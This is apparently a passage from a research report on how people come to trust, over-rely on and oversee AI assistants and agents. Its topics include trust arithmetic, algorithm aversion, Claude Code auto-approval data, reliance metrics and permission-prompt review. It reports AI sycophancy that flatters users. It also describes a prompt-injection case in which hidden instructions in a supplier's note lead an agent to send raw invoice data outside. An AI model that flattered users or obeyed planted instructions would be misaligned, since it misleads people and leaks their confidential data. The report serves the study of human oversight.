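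Distrust lowered people's scores in this experiment. The disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78 per cent of rounds, compared with 51 per cent for the Bayesian decision makers, which left less time for a second task that also earned points. They averaged 963 points out of 1,500, against 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers, and were not significantly better at detecting threats. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that people's initial inclination to trust automation still helped predict their trust after 40 rounds, alongside the automation's actual reliability.

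### What 200 clean actions show

The detectors in these experiments were wrong 10 to 38 per cent of the time, so participants saw many failures, but an agent's most damaging mistakes may be far rarer.

Suppose a user starts with no opinion about an agent, so that α and β are both 1 and every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) uses this flat prior, as statisticians call it, to represent complete uncertainty. If every success and failure counts as 1, then after n actions with f failures the expected failure rate is

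(f + 1) / (n + 2).

After 200 actions without a failure, this comes to 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. If one action in 1,000 does severe harm, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, the chance of seeing no such harm in 200 actions is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

| Clean actions so far | Expected failure rate | Rate that the user can be 95% sure of being below | Share of users who would have seen no severe harm, if it strikes once in 1,000 actions |
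|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.7% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5% |

After 200 uneventful actions, a user who followed the formula strictly would still expect severe harm in 0.5 per cent of actions, which is five times the true rate. The user would need about 3,000 uneventful actions to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below one in 1,000. But few people reason from a flat prior, and 200 uneventful actions can easily feel like proof that an agent is safe.

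A run of actions without severe harm is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If a user thinks the agent is equally likely to do severe harm once in 1,000 actions or once in 100,000, then 200 actions without severe harm should raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to 55 per cent.

The difference could easily determine whether the agent is worth using. Suppose each uneventful action saves 50 cents' worth of time and a severe harm costs €2,000. The user gains an average of about 48 cents per action if one action in 100,000 causes severe harm, but loses about €1.50 if one in 1,000 does. Even at the higher rate, 82 per cent of users would still be €100 ahead after 200 actions and would have no reason from their own experience to stop.

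Common mistakes are much easier to learn about. If an agent misfiles one email in 20, a user who notices the mistakes will see about ten in 200 emails, enough for a fair estimate of how often they happen. Small mistakes help predict severe ones only if they have the same cause. An agent that often misreads calendar dates might also misread a tax payment deadline, but a user can infer little from careful filing about whether an agent would pay a fraudulent invoice.

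If 10,000 people each gave this agent 200 actions, about 1,800 of them would suffer at least one severe harm. Most users would know of none, but a developer who collected reports of these harms could estimate the rate well. Users can learn from other people's experience, but second-hand information can change behaviour even when it is wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who had grown slow to respond to an alarm became quicker after hearing gossip that understated how often it gave false alarms.

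Guo and Yang also assume that the system's ability stays constant and that each result is known immediately. Neither assumption holds reliably for an AI agent. Its developer can replace the underlying model, so past results may not predict how well the new model will perform, and the user may not discover that a file has leaked until months later.

### After an algorithm makes a mistake

People can lose trust in a machine quickly after seeing it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off this mistake if it were their own, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made it.

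In the first of the five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, some participants saw the model's results on 15 applicants, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

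The model outperformed the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was a pound off. Half were told that it came from other people, and half were told that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

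Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would change their guess to 152, moving 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice. People showed the same preference in further experiments, where they predicted the popularity of songs and whom someone would find attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and they expected people to prefer the human advice.

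The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues' participants saw no errors before using the advice. Logg and colleagues also point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a human. Many later papers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 study as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it didn't find.

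People's appreciation of algorithms weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's, much as Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence would suggest. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts regularly, and giving the algorithm's advice too little weight made their forecasts less accurate. Acceptance also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that more than a billion people navigate with Google Maps, whereas people tend to resist algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective.

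*In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people divided about equally overall when offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't.

Users of an AI assistant rarely face such a stark choice, because they can edit a draft, ask a follow-up question or approve only part of a plan. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Aversion may therefore be weaker with language models than with the statistical models in the older experiments. The students in Chiatti and colleagues' study likewise preferred the middle option of using the AI system but verifying its answers.

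People's trust in language models also seems to depend on the task. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study trusted their agent less with the email it sent without a preview than with the other tasks, but they didn't lose trust in it altogether. Lee and See report a similar pattern in older plant simulations, where a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently.

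### Fluent and flattering answers

People build trust in an agent partly by counting its successes. Lee and See describe how people also judge an agent by the category it seems to belong to and respond emotionally to how it behaves. Fluent writing can affect both the judgment and the emotional response. In most readers' experience, someone who explains a tax rule clearly and without hesitation probably knows it. A language model can write just as smoothly when it has the rule wrong, so fluency is a poorer guide to a model's accuracy.

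The wording of advice can also affect its appeal. According to research that Lee and See cite, dominant people tend to prefer a computer that tells them "You should definitely do this", while submissive people prefer "Perhaps you should do this". An assistant that matched its tone to each user could seem more trustworthy to both groups, though its advice would be no better.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or tell them what they want to hear. Training can encourage it, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

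In the Beta model, flattery corrupts the tally. A user can count an error as a failure only after noticing it, so the success rate that the user sees is

r + (1 − r)(1 − q),

where r is the assistant's true accuracy and q is the chance that the user notices an error. Suppose an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and its user notices a quarter of its errors. The assistant will seem to be right 95 per cent of the time. If a more flattering version makes the user less inclined to look for errors, and q falls to a tenth, it will seem to be right 98 per cent of the time. Even if the flattering version is less accurate, at 75 per cent, it will seem to be right 97.5 per cent of the time. The user would rate it above the original although it makes more mistakes.

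These numbers are only illustrative, but more use wouldn't solve the problem, because a thousand more answers would make the user more certain of the inflated figure. To correct it, the user would have to check some answers against an independent source, such as the tax authority's guidance, whether or not they looked suspicious.

Flattery can also raise users' confidence in themselves. When an assistant praises a user's plan, the praise can feel like a second opinion. But if the assistant would have praised almost any plan, its praise is little evidence that this one is good.

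### Experienced users of Claude Code

Few experiments follow people for more than an hour or so, but companies can watch trust develop over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent at any point.

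Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. The rise was gradual, which fits the idea that trust builds with experience. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

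Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. A new user approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users may supervise better because they have learned when their attention is needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

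The same figures could also mean that people supervise less closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasised that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and in a session on full auto-approval nobody has to review any action before it happens. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching.

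Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were paying attention to the work. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. A rising interruption rate therefore doesn't show that users are catching more harmful actions. To show that, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions users catch, which Anthropic didn't measure.

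The new users' approvals may not have been careful. Anthropic has since reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness. But if new users were mostly approving prompts without checking them, the experienced users who turned the prompts off gave up less oversight than the rise in auto-approval suggests.

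The figures may also reflect differences between the people who stayed and those who left. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start, while more doubtful users may have given up early. To find out how much individuals change, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

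Outsiders can't easily check these findings. The data come from one company's product, and Claude made many of the classifications. For privacy reasons, even Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations. Anthropic also sells the agent, and its conclusion that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action suits its business, although the conclusion may still be right.

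The results may not carry over to agents for everyday tasks either. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and usually restore the previous version if it doesn't. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers built, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would include one or two that nobody could undo, so people could learn little from even a long clean record about how the agent handles irreversible actions.

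Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude work without asking for approval at each step, the default on several paid plans. The February figures partly reflected users' decisions to change a cautious default. New users on these plans now give Claude, by default, much of the freedom that experienced users had chosen to grant, before they have seen it succeed or fail.

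## Accepting wrong advice: over-reliance and how it is measured

People who let an agent act without approval are relying on it, and they may be right to. Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong output or action when the person could have done better. It is hard to measure because researchers need to know what the person would have done without the system.

### Answer, advice, answer again

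Researchers usually measure over-reliance by having each person answer a question alone, then answer it again after seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They showed 200 participants 16 hotel reviews each, some of them fake. Participants judged whether each review was genuine, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. The system was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

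When the advice matches the first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the disagreements, and calculate two rates from them:

- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct answer against wrong advice. It equals the number of correct answers kept, divided by the number of correct first answers that met wrong advice.
- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice. It equals the number of such switches, divided by the number of wrong first answers that met right advice.

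Over-reliance means giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. One measure is the share of correct answers a person keeps when the advice is wrong, and the other is the share of wrong answers they change when the advice is right. A person who can always tell good advice from bad scores 100 per cent on both.

Participants who saw the verdicts without explanation kept their correct answers 72 per cent of the time but switched to right advice only 30 per cent of the time, so their main fault was sticking with their own wrong answers. Their final answers were 53.9 per cent correct, slightly worse than the 55.5 per cent they scored before seeing any advice.

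Some researchers report only how often people agree with the AI, which can mislead. Suppose a cautious group and a trusting group each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and nobody changes an answer that the AI confirms:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Finally correct, cautious group | Finally correct, trusting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 |
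| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The cautious group ends up agreeing with the AI in 70 cases and the trusting group in 90, but both get 60 right. Each group would also have got 60 right without advice, and so would the AI on its own. The trusting group accepts more of the good advice, with a relative AI reliance of 75 per cent compared with the cautious group's 25 per cent, but its self-reliance is 50 percentage points lower. A group that settled every disagreement correctly would have got 80 right.

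*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of these measures, notes that there is still little research on whether they are valid across fields. The measures also require a person's first answer, which people rarely write down before they ask an assistant.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe two biases that can lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay alert to this bias. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

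Suppose an AI agent tells a traveller that a hotel is good value at €180 a night. If she accepts this because she assumes a computer must have compared the prices properly, she is showing automation bias. If she decides to judge for herself but now thinks of €150 as cheap, she has anchored on the agent's figure, as she could have on a friend's guess.

The two-step experiment largely removes anchoring, because participants answer before seeing the advice. Everyday assistants usually show the AI's draft or plan first, so two-step experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely on AI in ordinary use.

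### People and AI together

Another approach is to compare the performance of people with AI, people alone, and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three. It reports the resulting 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores.

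People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In the average experiment, it would have been more accurate to leave the whole task to the better of the two.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination produced a gain (g = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, this gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

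Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55 to 69 per cent on the reviews and from 81 to 90 per cent on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

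Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss has since reappeared in a larger collection of experiments. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The loss is somewhat larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap.

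### Cognitive surrender

Striking recent evidence of over-reliance comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave puzzles of this type to 1,372 people over three experiments. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, confidently explained, to others. This table shows the share of puzzles people solved in two of the experiments:

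| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator, in which the person still directs the reasoning.

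In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the AI consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people without AI (77 per cent against 65 per cent), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates over-reliance, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't record people's answers before they consulted the AI, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Having a faulty AI available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If the whole drop came from the puzzles on which they consulted it, and they would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, accuracy on those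 puzzles fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted the faulty AI, they followed its wrong answer on about 80 but got only about 27 fewer right than they would have without it, which is still a large loss.

A 30-second time limit made people less accurate but didn't remove the pattern. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But the bonus and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone, so having a faulty AI available still lowered their accuracy by almost 19 points, compared with about 12 for the others.

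Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask it. In another, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people could win or lose ten cents on each answer, those with AI asked it slightly less often and got 17 per cent right, still only about half as many as people without it.

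Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for the result. But the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable on these questions. Newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to a good assistant had some reason to expect a right answer.

### Whether people learn to doubt

If people over-rely on AI mainly because they expect it to be right, experience should correct them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult questions about science, logic and probability. Each participant discussed five questions with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some participants had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

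People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, participants didn't tell the two apart. The adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent. This fits the earlier point that people can count an assistant's errors only if they notice them. Participants also started out trusting their advisers. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, they initially trusted the AI 83 per cent of the time and the people 65 per cent.

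These conditions are deliberately harsh, because the AI was instructed to persuade people of false answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found much better results when the AI was trying to help. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. People's accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points when they worked with GPT-4o, and by 16 points even with Llama. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

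People sometimes over-relied on the AI, but they corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6 per cent of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3 per cent with Llama, and from a wrong answer to a right one on 29 and 25 per cent respectively.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations from an AI but couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. The two datasets used different tasks and participants, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. But being able to ask "why?" and point out a mistake gives people a chance to correct a bad answer. Conversation can also mislead people. Jones and colleagues found that advisers who could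 argue were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint.

### Explanations

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explaining the AI's advice reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, even though a bad explanation might expose a bad answer. Some participants saw each review with the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. They switched to right advice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who saw no highlighting, and kept their own correct answers about as often.

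In two other experiments, explanations also did not appear to help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately on advice by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers.

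This may be why the two meta-analyses disagree about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in 2026 they found that experiments where the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. If explanations mostly make people accept more advice, they will raise accuracy when the advice is usually right, even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. But the 2026 result is only a correlation across experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

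Explanations help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The earlier example of a prompt with a link to the provider's terms would make checking easy enough, but three paragraphs on why the contract is a good deal probably wouldn't. Consistent with this, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who relied more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while people who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less.

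### Stated confidence

An AI can also state how confident it is, which takes almost no time to read. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from this either. Stated confidence helps only if it is lower for wrong answers. An assistant that reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer may be right exactly nine times in ten, but its user can't use that number to tell which answers are wrong.

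The AI's confidence may be more useful for deciding what else to show users. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which ordinary explanations made people's reliance worse, while explanations that varied with the AI's confidence improved it.

### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting advice with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they go on. It might make them wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to an answer before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

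When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its suggestion and an explanation followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With forcing functions, people followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. This was an improvement, but people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of those cases.

Across all the meals, forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57 per cent with them and 56 without. Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have reduced accuracy when it was right, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent judging by the figures. They also made the software seem more complex to people. When people had to choose the best replacement as well as find the ingredient, forcing functions significantly improved performance against wrong advice only for those who enjoy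 mental effort.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to the work of an AI agent. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some identified what the plan assumed, some worked out how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and added no mental load, while doing both was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company choosing between the two by customer ratings would pick the less effective one.

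Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The evidence for feedback is stronger, with support from Shaw and Nave and from Jones and colleagues. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer soon afterwards, and a person who asks an assistant which pension to choose may not find out for 30 years whether the advice was right.

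### When deferring makes sense

A good policy for using advice can still lead people to accept some wrong advice, though everything above treats this as a failure. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system may be the best choice. Their results support this. In the first experiment, people gained 25.2 points when the AI was right and lost 14.3 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more or less accurate AI, access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

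According to Schemmer and colleagues, if an AI's errors are random and people can't detect them, people should always defer to the AI when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if some errors follow a pattern that people can recognise.

A human check can therefore easily make a good system worse. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, a person alone is right in 700, and their errors are unrelated. The person would be right in 35 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 285 of the 950 it gets right. If the person reviews the AI's answers and corrects 28 of its errors, accuracy improves only if they wrongly overrule the AI in fewer than 28 of those 285 cases, or about 10 per cent. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who had no explanation stuck to their own wrong answers about 70 per cent of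 the time. People would presumably defer more to an AI they knew to be 95 per cent accurate, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

Someone who always accepted this AI's answers would over-rely on it in 35 cases out of 1,000, but would still get 250 more right than they would alone. A rate of over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show that people are using a system badly. Researchers also have to weigh it against the errors people would make by rejecting the system's advice.

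The case for deferring is weaker when the person has information the AI lacks. An AI may be much better than its user at comparing internet contracts but not have been told that the user is moving house in March. It may then be better for each side to do the part it is better informed about than for the person to redo the AI's part. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results in experiments that split the task between people and AI, though this too is only a correlation. Deferring also assumes that the AI aims to give correct advice. Jones and colleagues' advisers argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them, so average accuracy measured under honest conditions would not show how far to trust them.

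Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some cost more than others. Suppose the reviewer in the example corrects 28 errors but wrongly blocks 100 good decisions, so that accuracy falls from 95 to 87.8 per cent. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, if each error would have cost €50 and each blocked decision was worth €10, the review saves €1,400 and loses €1,000, a net gain of €400. If each error would have cost only €20, the review would lose €440.

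## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

A user who answers an agent's permission prompts does much the same job as the reviewer in that example. The value of this job depends largely on what share of harmful actions the user stops. Several experiments in 2026 found that this share was often low.

### From proposal to click

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the agent proposes to run a script called setup.py, for example, the user sees the command and can allow it, allow it and stop further questions of that kind, or refuse. To judge the command, the user would need to know what the script does, whether its effects are reversible, and whether the task requires it.

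Approval prompts rarely contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports of damaged files it examined, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to their files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

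Even a full description of an action may not be enough for a user to catch a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To catch the problem, the user must remember the restriction and know how the agent built the file.

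Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
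| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

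An agent that asks for approval 200 times a day takes up 67 minutes of its user's time at 20 seconds a prompt, and nearly two hours at 33 seconds. Few people will do this for long before approval fatigue sets in or they turn the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, since it may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

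Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or destructive commands, without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70 per cent against 43), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents.

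### Watching for something rare

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth began to study in 1943 why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. Operators lost about 10 to 15 per cent of their efficiency after half an hour. This decline with time on a task is called the vigilance decrement. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed.

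Since the early 1960s researchers have separated two possible explanations with signal detection theory, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe. A person may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or may start to demand more evidence before reporting one. Let H be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer flags and F the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

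d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells the two apart, and

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

is the criterion, or how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in 100, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A change of criterion alone could produce this increase in misses. Suppose a reviewer misses 7 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 7 per cent of harmless items, so that d′ is 2.95 and c is zero. If the reviewer starts to need more evidence before flagging an item, but can still tell targets from harmless items equally well (d′ stays the same), misses could rise to 30 per cent while false alarms fall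 to about 0.8 per cent.

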